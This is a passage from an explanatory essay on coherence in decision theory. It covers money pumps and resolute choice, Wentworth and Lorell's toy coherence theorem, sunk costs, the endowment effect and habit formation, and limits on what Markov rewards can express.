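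But at the last offer she refuses to trade one lump for three, although she prefers three. A newcomer with the same tastes, cup and money would accept. So memory protects her only by making her choices depend on history, as it did for the egg's owner.

Or she could decide at the start to refuse everything and stick to that plan. This approach is called *resolute choice*. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as defenses of cyclic preferences.

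| Version | What happens at the offer of three lumps | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| She acts against her preference | She wants three lumps but refuses | It is irrational to choose what she likes less, all things considered |
| She changes her preferences | She now likes one lump best | If she has to give up the cycle to be safe, the cycle was irrational |
| She removes her ability to deviate | She can't accept | Making a plan doesn't remove that ability, and a way of removing it would be an extra option that could carry a price |
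| She has a second-order preference for being steadfast | It outweighs her taste for sugar | It belongs among her overall preferences, which are what the axioms apply to |
| She counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | She likes "one lump, as planned" better than "three lumps, against the plan" | Having made a plan is no reason to stick to it now |
| She keeps to the plan unless she prefers not to | She prefers three lumps, so she accepts | It doesn't protect her here |

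His objection to changing her preferences is hard to answer, because a woman who escapes by giving up her cyclic preferences is no counterexample to the claim that she should give them up. His objection to counting the plan as part of the outcome is more open to dispute, because it relies on a view about what a rational person may care about, and he acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. Someone who values keeping her resolutions for its own sake could reject it, and she would then have a preference about histories.

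Gustafsson also assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on parts of the decision problem that are already closed. This is very plausible for an agent that cares only about final states, but it is the point in dispute for an agent that cares about its history. An agent with cyclic preferences over final states can therefore escape the money pump, but only if it stops basing its choices on final states alone.

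Gustafsson doesn't claim that traders like his are common. He argues that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences that would force someone to pay for nothing in some possible situation are irrational even if she never faces that situation. That may be a good standard for judging preferences, but it is weak evidence about which preferences real agents will have. A coffee drinker who never meets such a trader loses nothing through her cyclic preferences, so she has no losses to learn from.

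## What else is ruled out when only the final state counts?

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result about inconsistent choices without using traders or money. Their agent moves through a series of states and cares only about the last one. They show that some policies are optimal for this agent only if it values all final states equally, in which case every policy is optimal.

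### An agent that never moves

The theorem applies to deterministic MDPs, in which the current state and action determine the next state. The process runs for a fixed number of steps and gives reward only at the end. The agent's policy may depend on the current state and the time, but not on the path so far. A policy counts as optimal only if it does as well as possible from every state, including states the agent would never reach from its usual starting point.

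Suppose an agent can move freely between the three rooms, has ten moves, and follows a policy of staying wherever it is. If finishing in A, B or C is worth 0, 5 or 10, the policy is optimal for an agent that starts in C. But an agent that starts in A or B finishes with 0 or 5 when it could have had 10. Staying put is optimal from all three rooms only if they have the same utility, because the agent can reach any room from any other. An observer might well describe an agent with equal utilities for all three rooms as content anywhere.

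### Working back from the last step

The proof calculates what each state is worth before the end. Let $u(s)$ be the utility of finishing in state $s$ at time $T$. The value of an earlier state is the best value that the agent can reach from it in one move:

$$V(s,T) = u(s), \qquad V(s,t) = \max_{s'} V(s',t+1).$$

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to one of the available states with the highest value.

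A traveller with two moves left can go to the station or the harbour from either her hotel or the museum. Her policy is to go to the station from the hotel and to the harbour from the museum. The first choice is optimal only if the station is worth at least as much as the harbour, and the second only if the reverse is true. If both choices are optimal, the station and the harbour must therefore have equal value.

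Suppose her policy then takes her from the station to Paris and from the harbour to Dublin. Under an optimal policy, a state is worth as much as the final state the policy reaches from it. The station is therefore worth $u(\text{Paris})$, the harbour is worth $u(\text{Dublin})$, and the two cities must have the same utility. If she went on to Paris from both places, her choices would imply nothing about her utilities, because an agent that cares only about final states can be arbitrarily inconsistent about routes to the same one.

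For the general case, write $F(s,t)$ for the final state that the policy reaches from $s$ at time $t$. Whenever the agent moves to $a$ at time $t$ although it could have moved to $b$, optimality requires

$$u(F(a,t)) \ge u(F(b,t)).$$

Each of these inequalities is a revealed preference between two final states. If one chain of them leads from X to Y and another leads back from Y to X, then X and Y must have the same utility. If such chains connect every pair of final states in both directions, the only possible utility function is the trivial one, which assigns every final state the same utility.

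Conversely, if the chains don't connect all the final states in both directions, the policy is optimal for some utility function that isn't constant. To construct one, we can group the final states that the chains force to have equal utility. The preferences between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have merged those groups. So we can number the groups 0, 1, 2 and so on, giving the higher number to the preferred group whenever there is a preference between two. If the utility of each final state is the number of its group, every inequality holds and the policy is optimal. Since there are at least two groups, at least two final states differ in utility.

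### The visitor with two doors

A visitor can enter a house by the front door or the side door, and both doors lead to prize rooms A and B. She picks A if she came in at the front and B if she came in at the side. Suppose A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 7. She chooses correctly after entering at the front, but gives up 3 after entering at the side. If the values are swapped, she gives up 3 after entering at the front instead. Both choices are optimal only if A and B are worth the same.

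If she can finish only in the two prize rooms, her policy fits only the trivial utility function, which values every outcome equally. But if she could also have finished in the garden and never does, she may value each prize room at 1 and the garden at 0. Her choices still show that she values the two rooms equally.

A tie can also extend to rooms that she never compares directly. Suppose the house has a third prize room, C, and two more doors that each lead to B or C. If she picks B from one door and C from the other, then B and C are worth the same. Since A and B are already tied, A and C are also worth the same, although no door offers her a choice between them.

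An experimenter could find this out by starting the visitor at each door, provided that only the final room matters to her. A single trial isn't enough, because the room she ended up in may be the one she likes best. The theorem rules out some behavior only because it also covers what the agent would do from other states. If the visitor always uses the front door, her odd policy for the side door never makes her worse off.

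### Checking stored values

Wentworth had approached the same subject through computer programming in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). A cache stores earlier results so that a program doesn't have to calculate them again. In a cache of Fibonacci numbers, each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If three entries in a row are 3, 5 and 11, a programmer can tell that at least one is wrong without looking at the rest. Wentworth calls a cache *coherent* if it passes all such local checks.

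He then applies the idea to a game. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns, and only the final number counts. On each turn the player chooses one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The value of 23 on one turn must therefore equal the highest value among those four numbers on the next turn. If a cache gives 23 a value of 40 on one turn and 70 a value of 60 on the next, it contains an error.

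This check is the equation for $V$ from the proof. It doesn't involve the player's goal, because the final utilities enter only at the last turn and the relation between earlier values depends on which moves are possible. So an engineer who finds values stored inside a trained system could test them without knowing the system's goal. If they fail, they are not the correct values for any final-state utility.

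A system whose values fail the test can still maximize a final-state utility, though Wentworth concludes that it can't. If the cache is correct except that every value for the fifth turn is too high by 1, the values fail the test, but the player still ranks the available options correctly and plays perfectly. The theorem about policies avoids this problem because it concerns only choices, not the numbers behind them.

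### Ties

Whether a value function fits a system's choices can also depend on how ties are treated. In the same essay, Wentworth describes a system that trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie, depending on what it starts with, even though it could keep what it has. It never makes opposite choices between the same two foods, but its choices form a cycle like those in a money pump. If a system must choose at random between equally good options, these fixed choices imply strict preferences, and no value function fits them. If it may break ties in any way, a value function that rates the three foods equally fits.

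When the agent in the three rooms has one free move left, a policy names a next room for each current room, so there are 27 policies. In six of them, the agent's three choices are all different, as when it always stays put or always moves on to the next room. Those six are optimal only if all three rooms have equal utility. Each of the other 21 leaves at least one room that the agent never chooses, so the policy is optimal under a utility function that ranks the other two rooms equally and that room below them. If we don't allow ties, only the three policies that always go to the same room can be optimal.

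The strict version of the theorem therefore excludes 6 policies out of 27, while the rule against ties excludes 24. The gap widens with more rooms. With nine rooms, fewer than one policy in a thousand is compatible only with complete indifference. So most of the restriction comes from assuming that the agent isn't indifferent between many of its options.

### Agents that are nearly optimal

No real agent is perfectly optimal, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that their argument extends to agents that come close. Suppose a policy never loses more than $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy from the same state. If the agent chooses A over B in one place, B can be worth at most $\varepsilon$ more than A. If it chooses B over A in another, A can be worth at most $\varepsilon$ more than B. Together,

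$$|V(A,t) - V(B,t)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The visitor who values room A at 10 and room B at 7 is within 3 of optimal, and her inconsistency shows that the rooms differ in value by at most 3.

The bound weakens along a chain. If C is worth 4, she still never loses more than 3 at any door, but A and C now differ by 6. With ten links the difference could reach 30. The size of $\varepsilon$ also means little by itself, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Dividing every utility by 100 would bring the visitor within 0.03 of optimal without changing anything she does. To use the result, an observer has to compare $\varepsilon$ with the gap between the best and worst final states.

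### Rewards before the end

If the agent can also receive rewards for its actions along the way, the theorem no longer rules anything out. Suppose the agent that stays put for ten steps in rooms worth 0, 5 and 10 gets a reward of 11 each time it stays. Starting in A, it collects 110. If it moved to C once and stayed there, it would collect nine rewards of 11 and a final 10, for a total of 109. Staying put is now the best policy from every room. The visitor's choices also become optimal if A is worth 10, B is worth 8, and she gets 3 for walking straight ahead, which leads to A from the front door and to B from the side door.

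Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and conclude that coherence constrains an agent when its actions serve a goal far in the future. Someone who books a hall in March for a party in June gets nothing from the booking itself, so her choices in between have to fit together. The same constraints apply in any stretch without rewards, no matter how many rewards there are elsewhere.

A distant goal can always be turned into a nearby one. If we know how good a party each action will lead to, we can score the actions directly, and an agent that maximizes the score will maximize the quality of the party. But not every nearby goal can be turned into a distant one. The agent that gets 11 for staying put is maximizing something nearby, and no preference among the final rooms would produce the same policy.

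Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto (2024) make this contrast a matter of degree in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. Every policy is optimal for some reward function on states and actions, but most policies are not optimal for any reward function that rewards only very few transitions, if the agent can get from any state to any other. Their measure compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. A policy is more coherent if the second method is more likely to produce it, relative to the first.

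To estimate this ratio, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each source. If the classifier gives a policy an 80 percent chance of having come from a reward function, the policy's coherence is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In small deterministic environments where the agent could always stay in place, the most useful clue was how many states a policy kept the agent in forever. Policies with many such states were more likely to be random. Optimal policies were much harder to tell from random ones in environments with randomly drawn transition probabilities, so a policy's measured coherence depends heavily on the test environment.

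### Only one path to each final state

The visitor's inconsistency arises because two doors lead to the same two rooms. It can't arise if paths never merge. Suppose a program types three letters, each of them A or B, and the state is the text so far. There are eight possible final texts and seven points where the program must choose, so there are 128 policies. Each is optimal for some utility function without ties. We can rank the text the program actually types first, and rank the others by what it would do if someone had changed its earlier letters.

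A commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that this applies to language models as researchers usually describe them. The state is the text so far, each action appends more text, and no two paths lead to the same text. Every language model then counts as coherent, which the commenter found unsatisfying. The same problem arises for the exact state of the universe under reversible physics. The theorem rules out behavior only if the states leave out enough of the past that different paths can lead to the same state.

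### When the agent can't see the state

Suppose a prize is in room B or room C, and the agent has one move left and no idea which room to choose. It goes to B. If the prize was in C, the agent has moved to an empty room when it could have had the prize. It prefers the prize and guessed wrong, but by the reasoning in the proof, it prefers the empty room.

Wentworth and Lorell's proof assumes that an optimal agent moves to the best state within reach, which an agent can't do if it doesn't know which state it is in. They say the proof fails under partial observation, though they expect that adding some randomness to the transitions would be easy. Under partial observation, an agent might also act just to store information for later, such as by leaving a note. A full theorem would have to derive both the agent's beliefs and its utilities from its behavior, and theirs derives only the utilities.

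### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

One critic objected that the theorem begs the question, because Wentworth and Lorell seem to start with a utility function, whereas classical results such as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derive one from preferences. The objection is only partly fair, since the converse half of their proof builds a utility function from the agent's choices alone. They do, however, assume that the utility is over final states.

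They answer that coherence was always about utility over some specific thing, not just anything. This is a good reply to the complaint that the theorem is empty, but the critic also asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to be the kind of agent the theorem describes.

Here Wentworth relies on an earlier essay, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), which treats optimization as pushing the world into a small set of states. The mathematics comes from data compression, where an efficient code gives likely states short descriptions. If the three rooms have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and we assign them probabilities in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, the best code describes them in about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits. Each extra unit of utility saves one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as making the world's description as short as possible on average. A system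 that reliably steers a distant part of the world into a few states therefore acts as if it were maximizing a utility function over that part.

The critic replied that an observer can choose the code after seeing the result. Whatever the result, some code gives it the shortest description. So the equivalence distinguishes steering from drifting only if the observer fixes the code in advance or, as in the theorem, checks whether the same code fits what the system does from many starting points.

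Even a system that steers the distant future may also care about other things. Commenting on Wentworth's essay, Byrnes objected to its contrast between coherent pursuit of a long-term goal and the behavior of a rock. His example is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honor all the time. Bob plans ahead, and his choices between two equally honorable ways of earning money should be consistent. If he turns down a profitable lie, he may end up with more debt than necessary, but he hasn't made a mistake, because he also wants to act with honor.

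## Are sunk costs, habits and reference points ruled out?

Bob refuses to lie because of how he wants to act from now on, but people also let the past affect their choices. They sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, or ask more for a mug than they would have paid an hour earlier. If only the final state counts, the past can matter only through its traces in the present. These choices then look like mistakes, though some of them depend on traces that a coarse description of the state leaves out.

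### Choosing as if the tree began here

A decision tree is a diagram of an agent's possible choices and the chance events between them. The *forward-looking condition* requires the agent to choose at each point as if the tree began there, ignoring earlier choices and anything that might have happened but didn't. Economists often call this condition consequentialism, which has a different meaning in ethics. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls it separability.

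An agent that maximizes expected utility over final states always meets this condition. Suppose she reaches a certain choice with probability $p$, and the expected utility of everything that could happen otherwise is $K$. A plan to take option $x$ at that point is worth

$$p\,EU(x) + (1-p)\,K.$$

The second term is the same for every $x$, so neither $K$ nor $p$ affects which option is best. The same is true of Markov rewards, because the rewards an agent has already collected add the same amount to every option. With a utility over histories, $EU(x)$ can depend on how the agent got there, so the condition can fail.

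The economist Peter Hammond argued in the other direction in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He derived the ordering and independence axioms from the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences (quoted in Levi, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, 2012). *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) spells out what the derivation needs. If an agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences, meets the forward-looking condition, and judges a multi-stage lottery by its overall probabilities, then she is sure to carry out her plans if and only if she satisfies independence.

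Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that shows how an agent who violates independence gets into trouble. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If she draws an orange ball, she gets a fixed prize. If she draws a white one, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. When the orange prize is also $1 million, many people plan to take the certain million, because it guarantees a fortune. When the orange prize is nothing, many plan to gamble, because the overall choice is then between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

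Once she has drawn a white ball, she can no longer win the orange prize, and a forward-looking agent faces the same choice in both cases. The table is based on the assumption that she would take the million if offered only this choice.

| Type of agent | Orange prize of $1 million | Orange prize of nothing | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to take the million and takes it | Plans to gamble, then takes the million | Carrying out her plans |
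| Sophisticated | Plans to take the million and takes it | Foresees that she would take the million, so plans on that | Judging plans by their overall probabilities |
| Resolute | Plans to take the million and takes it | Plans to gamble and gambles | The forward-looking condition |

A trader could exploit the myopic agent. When the orange prize is nothing, she would pay a little before the draw to exchange the million for the gamble, and after drawing a white ball she would pay again to change back. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* makes this point and concludes that an agent protects herself by following through on her plans, and that she can do so without satisfying independence.

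### Risks that are over

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina rejected the forward-looking condition for agents like these. He argued that a risk still matters after someone has "borne" it. At the white ball, his agent still compares the complete lotteries she compared at the start, including the 89 percent chance that didn't come up, so she still prefers the gamble when the orange prize was nothing.

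McClennen reached a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he developed resolute choice, the approach that Gustafsson rejects as a defense of cyclic preferences. Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's models as substantially equivalent, though the past affects choice through the agent's preferences in Machina's model and through her resolve in McClennen's.

An analogy with meals makes Machina's position more plausible. Lunch is over by the evening, but it still affects what someone wants for dinner. The analogy is imperfect because lunch leaves her less hungry, which is a fact about her present state, while a risk that never materialized may leave only a memory. If the memory makes her relieved or anxious, the state could include those feelings, but otherwise her preference is about the past.

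Giving up separability also makes planning harder. An agent that satisfies it can plan by working back from the last step, a method called *dynamic programming*. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes that without separability this method is at best an auxiliary tool, because the best last choice may depend on everything that came before.

It is unclear how often people choose as Machina's agent does, because few studies have examined how people update their preferences in the middle of a decision (*Who Are I*, 2021). It is also unsettled whether such choices are rational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if someone values a pattern of risk for its own sake, showing that she gets worse outcomes doesn't prove her irrational. That seems right, but such a person isn't maximizing a utility over final states alone.

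### The mother who won't toss again

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that when two people equally deserve a good, it can be better to toss a coin for it than to give it outright to either of them. Machina illustrated this with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose, like the parent with the concert ticket.

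Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin could now argue that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. If his mother chose as if the decision tree began here, she would have to agree, now and after every later toss, and nobody would ever get the treat. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain her preference by supposing that half a chance of a good is worth more than half the good. For instance, let a chance $q$ of the treat be worth $\sqrt{q}$ to a child. Giving the treat to Abigail outright then has a total value of 1, while a fair toss has a value of

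$$\sqrt{\tfrac12} + \sqrt{\tfrac12} \approx 1.41.$$

If the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, Benjamin's overall chance rises to 3/4 and Abigail's falls to 1/4, for a total of about 1.37. So this second toss would make the procedure less fair. If the mother tossed again whoever won, the chances would stay equal, but the second toss would achieve nothing.

The calculation includes the chance that Benjamin had before the first toss. A second mother who has the same treat and the same children but hasn't tossed yet faces the same final states, and she should toss. No utility function over who gets the treat can make both mothers strictly prefer what they do. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that Machina's mother must either let something she doesn't value affect her choice or stop being purely forward-looking. She seems to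 value fairness, so giving up pure forward-looking choice fits her better, unless we redescribe the outcomes to include how the winner got the treat.

Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a planner who can either give a 100-gram cake to one person or lose 5 grams of it and toss a coin to decide which of two others gets the rest. She may prefer the toss because it spreads the chances. But once the coin has landed, she could still give all 100 grams to the first person instead of 95 to the winner. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this would take back the benefit she gave the other two, who had a real chance only if she meant to honor the result. If the outcomes include only grams of cake, she violates the forward-looking condition by giving the winner the 95 grams. If they also include the chances people had, she satisfies it, at least formally.

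Another possible explanation for the refusal to toss again is that the winner now owns the treat. If so, the toss has changed the present state, and including ownership in the description of that state distinguishes the two mothers without any preference about the past.

### Money already spent

A company has spent 80 on a project that needs another 20 to finish and will then pay 15. Finishing leaves the company with a total loss of 85, and stopping leaves it with a loss of 80. The 80 is lost either way, so a forward-looking manager compares only the remaining cost of 20 with the payoff of 15, and stops. If the payoff were 25, she would be right to finish even though the project as a whole would lose 75, because stopping would lose 80.

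Spending the 80 can still affect her choice by making the company poorer. She might turn down a risky venture that she would have accepted with 80 more in the bank. We can separate this effect from a concern with the *sunk cost*, the money she can't get back, by comparing her with a manager who took over the same half-finished project for free and has the same bank balance. If both managers care only about final states and value them alike, they have the same reasons to finish the project.

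Real people seem to respond to sunk costs. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) had a theatre randomly charge season-ticket buyers either the full price of $15 or a discounted price for the same ticket. Those who paid full price went to about 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with about 3.3 for those who got a discount.

Robert Nozick offers one defense of such behavior in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He describes someone who wants to see more plays but knows that he won't feel like going out on a cold evening. If he hates to waste money, he can buy his tickets early so that this aversion gets him to the theatre. This defense appeals to future effects, but it supports buying the tickets better than it supports going. On the night, a forward-looking agent goes only if staying at home would make him worse off later, for example by weakening a useful habit. Otherwise,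 he needs the same resolve as McClennen's agent.

Thomas Kelly, in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), appeals to the past itself, since people may want earlier sacrifices, including other people's, not to have been in vain. Their present actions can determine whether anything came of a sacrifice, though they can't undo it. If the manager puts a value of 10 on redeeming the earlier effort, finishing the project becomes worth 5 more than stopping. Finishing is then not a miscalculation, because she cares about something that the company's final bank balance doesn't show.

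Ryan Doody's *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2019) defends honoring sunk costs based on how a life looks to other people. Someone who drops a project may reveal that she chose badly or changed her mind, which makes her look like a less reliable partner, so she may reasonably want her actions to fit a more flattering story. To the extent that she wants people to think well of her, she cares about a future effect, because their beliefs will be part of the later state. If she would still want her actions to fit together if nobody could ever find out, she has a preference about her history.

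### Two people, one mug

In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some participants a coffee mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. Of those given the mug, 89 percent kept it, while only 10 percent of those given the chocolate exchanged it for the mug. In a third group, who could choose either item, 56 percent took the mug. All three groups faced the same two final states, so if only those states mattered, the groups should have chosen alike, apart from chance differences in taste and people who didn't care either way.

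The *endowment effect* is the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to a random half of a class of 44 students and let the students trade. If ownership did not affect how much they valued the mugs, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands in each round, but over four rounds the students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted at least $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay no more than about $2.25 to $2.75.

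Buyers and sellers don't face quite the same final states, because a buyer has to pay out of her own pocket. In another experiment the researchers therefore added *choosers*, who could take either a mug or a sum of money. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. At a price of $5, a typical seller would keep the mug and a typical chooser would take the money, although each could leave with the mug or with $5 more. A single utility function $u$ over final states would need both

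$$u(\text{mug}, w) > u(\text{no mug}, w+5) \quad\text{and}\quad u(\text{no mug}, w+5) > u(\text{mug}, w),$$

where $w$ is the money they already have.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky explained such choices by *loss aversion*. People judge a change $x$ from a *reference point*, such as what they own now, and losses count for more than gains. In the version they published in 1992,

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0, \end{cases}$$

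with estimates of $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. If we ignore the slight curve and set $\alpha$ to 1, someone who values gaining a mug at $3.12 should want $7.02 to give one up. That is very close to the sellers' $7.12, though Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\lambda$ from choices between gambles, and with the curve the prediction is $7.84. The theory does less well with the buyers. If they had treated the price as a loss, they should have offered about $1.39, so they apparently thought of spending a few dollars in some other way.

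Because $v$ depends on both where someone starts and where she ends, it behaves like a reward on transitions. But it doesn't make leaving a state and returning to it attractive, since gaining the mug and then losing it has a total value of $3.12 - 7.02 = -3.90$. A loss-averse person is therefore more likely to pass up good trades than to pay to end up where she started.

Whether the mug owner is making a mistake is a separate question. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage concluded that the man had made an error. The final state is the same whether he buys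 the radio with the car or later, and once he notices this, he no longer wants to choose differently in the two cases. The mug owner might react the same way, or she might say that parting with something really does hurt.

### What people expected to have

The size of the endowment effect depends heavily on the circumstances. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) found no significant gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs when they gave participants training, paid practice and anonymity. John List (2003) offered swaps of collectibles to people at a sports-card show. Dealers accepted nearly half the time, about the rate expected if ownership made no difference, while other visitors accepted about a quarter of the time.

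Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin offered an explanation in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). In their account, the reference point is what a person recently expected to have, not what she owns. A dealer expects to sell her stock, so selling it doesn't feel like a loss. Total utility is the ordinary value of what she gets plus a term for gains and losses compared with her expectations:

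$$u(c \mid r) = \sum_k \bigl[m_k(c_k) + \mu\bigl(m_k(c_k) - m_k(r_k)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $c$ is what she gets, $r$ is what she expected, $m_k$ is the ordinary value of each good $k$, and $\mu$ gives losses more weight than gains.

Suppose a mug has an ordinary value of $4 to its owner, and the extra term adds each gain once and subtracts each loss three times. If she expects to keep the mug, selling it for $p$ gives her $2p - 12$ and keeping it gives her 4, so she sells only for more than $8. If she expects to sell, selling gives her $p$ and keeping the mug gives her $8 - 3p$, so she sells for anything above $2. At $5, she carries out whichever plan she expected to. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a *personal equilibrium* and suggest that she will pick the best one available. Here that is selling, which is worth 5 to her, while keeping the mug is worth 4.

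Her expectation is a fact about her mind when she chooses, so if the state includes it, the two choices start from different states, and they look inconsistent only to an observer who sees just mugs and money. A utility over final states can assign the outcomes different values only if the final state also includes her expectation, or a matching feeling of gain or loss. The evidence that expectations set the reference point is mixed. Ericson and Fuster (2011) found that people were more likely to keep an item if they had been told that they probably couldn't exchange it, while Heffetz and List (2014) found little sign that expectations mattered.

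### Habits and the stock of past consumption

Habits fit into the state more easily. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy sum up a person's past consumption in a single number, a stock that grows with use and fades with time. In discrete steps,

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,S_t + c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is what she consumes in period $t$ and $\delta$ is the share of the stock that fades. Her utility depends on her current consumption and her current stock. A good is addictive if a larger stock makes her want more of it, and the addiction is harmful if a larger stock also makes her worse off.

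Suppose a coffee drinker's utility for the day is $(1 + S/2)\,c - S$, where $S$ is her habit stock and $c$ is 1 if she drinks a cup and 0 if she doesn't. The cup's price and later effects subtract another 2. With a stock of 0, a cup would leave her at −1 instead of 0, so she refuses it. With a stock of 4, a cup leaves her at −3 instead of −4, so she drinks it. The habit makes her worse off, but it also makes her want the coffee more.

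Including the stock of past consumption in the state doesn't allow for every effect of history. If half the stock fades each day, someone who drank four cups of coffee yesterday and one today has a stock of 3, and so does someone who drank none yesterday and three today. Becker and Murphy's theory implies that the two want coffee equally if they are otherwise alike. It also predicts that people will smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year, because a smaller stock will then be worth more to them. Someone who simply repeated what she did yesterday would ignore next year's price.

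Recording the stock of past consumption doesn't remove every conflict, though. Lotito describes Hammond's example of a person who would most like to take a drug for a while and stop before it harms her, would next prefer never to take it, and would least like to become an addict. Once she has started, she prefers to continue. A myopic agent becomes an addict, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one starts and stops in time. Becker and Murphy's addict has no such conflict, because she ranks combinations of consumption and stock the same way throughout. Their model therefore makes it hard to explain why so many smokers pay for help to stop. Recording the stock explains why a person wants the drug more after using it, but not why she now rejects a plan she made knowing that this would happen.

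### Error, preference or missing variable

Whether someone's response to the past is a mistake depends on her reasons, which her behavior may not reveal. Hammond quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa's proposal that behavior is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The behavior of Savage's car buyer is irrational by this standard. If someone would not want to change her behavior, we can ask whether she would make the same choice given a different history but the same relevant facts about the present. If she would, the original description of the state left out a variable. Otherwise, she has a preference about the past.

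| Pattern | Test | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the project because 80 would be "wasted" | She changes her mind when she sees that the 80 is lost either way | Error |
| Going to the play to keep up a useful habit | She stays at home if missing it wouldn't weaken the habit | Missing variable: the strength of the habit |
| Finishing to protect a reputation | She stops if nobody will ever know | Missing variable: other people's beliefs |
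| Finishing so that a sacrifice wasn't in vain | She finishes even if nobody will ever know | Preference about the past |
| Refusing to toss the coin again | She refuses even if the toss gave Abigail no right to the treat | Preference about the past; if the right is her reason, a missing variable |
| Wanting more coffee after drinking it often | She wants the same amount whenever her stock is the same | Missing variable: the stock |
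| Asking more for a mug because she owns it | She lowers her price when she compares herself with a chooser | Error; if she doesn't, a missing variable or a preference about the past |

The mug owner is the hardest to classify. If she would feel bad about giving up the mug, that feeling is part of the later state, and a utility function over final states can count it. If she would feel nothing but still thinks giving up a mug is worse than never having had one, she cares about the change itself. Her price could be $7.12 in both cases, so the price alone doesn't show which case applies.

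## Which tasks can no Markov reward express?

People who train agents by reinforcement learning know which behavior they want and need a reward that will produce it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a suitable Markov reward doesn't always exist.

### Three kinds of task

They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, but can communicate it only through a reward function. Bob's environment is an MDP without the rewards. Alice can define her task in three ways:

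- As a set of acceptable policies. A reward *realizes* this task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.
- As an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. A reward realizes it if the expected returns follow Alice's order.
- As an ordering of histories of a fixed length. For instance, Alice may want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else to reach a halfway point in under twenty. A reward realizes this task if the returns of the histories follow her order.

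The policies here are all deterministic and memoryless. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard for the first kind of task, which lets acceptable policies differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

### One pill a day

Suppose a robot looks after a patient who needs exactly one pill a day. The state is the time of day, morning or evening. In each state the robot either gives a pill or doesn't, and both actions lead to the other state. There are four policies. Giving a pill only in the morning or only in the evening is acceptable, while giving two pills a day or none is not. Abel and colleagues' main example has this structure, and they compare it to XOR ("one or the other but not both").

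Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in the morning, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the rewards in the evening. If the robot starts in the morning, taking action $i$ every morning and action $j$ every evening has the return

$$V_{ij} = (m_i + \gamma e_j)(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{m_i + \gamma e_j}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

If both acceptable policies are optimal, then $V_{12} \ge V_{11}$ and $V_{21} \ge V_{22}$. Adding these gives

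$$V_{12} + V_{21} \ge V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

But both sides contain the same four rewards, so they are equal, and neither of the original inequalities can be strict. Giving two pills and giving none are therefore also optimal.

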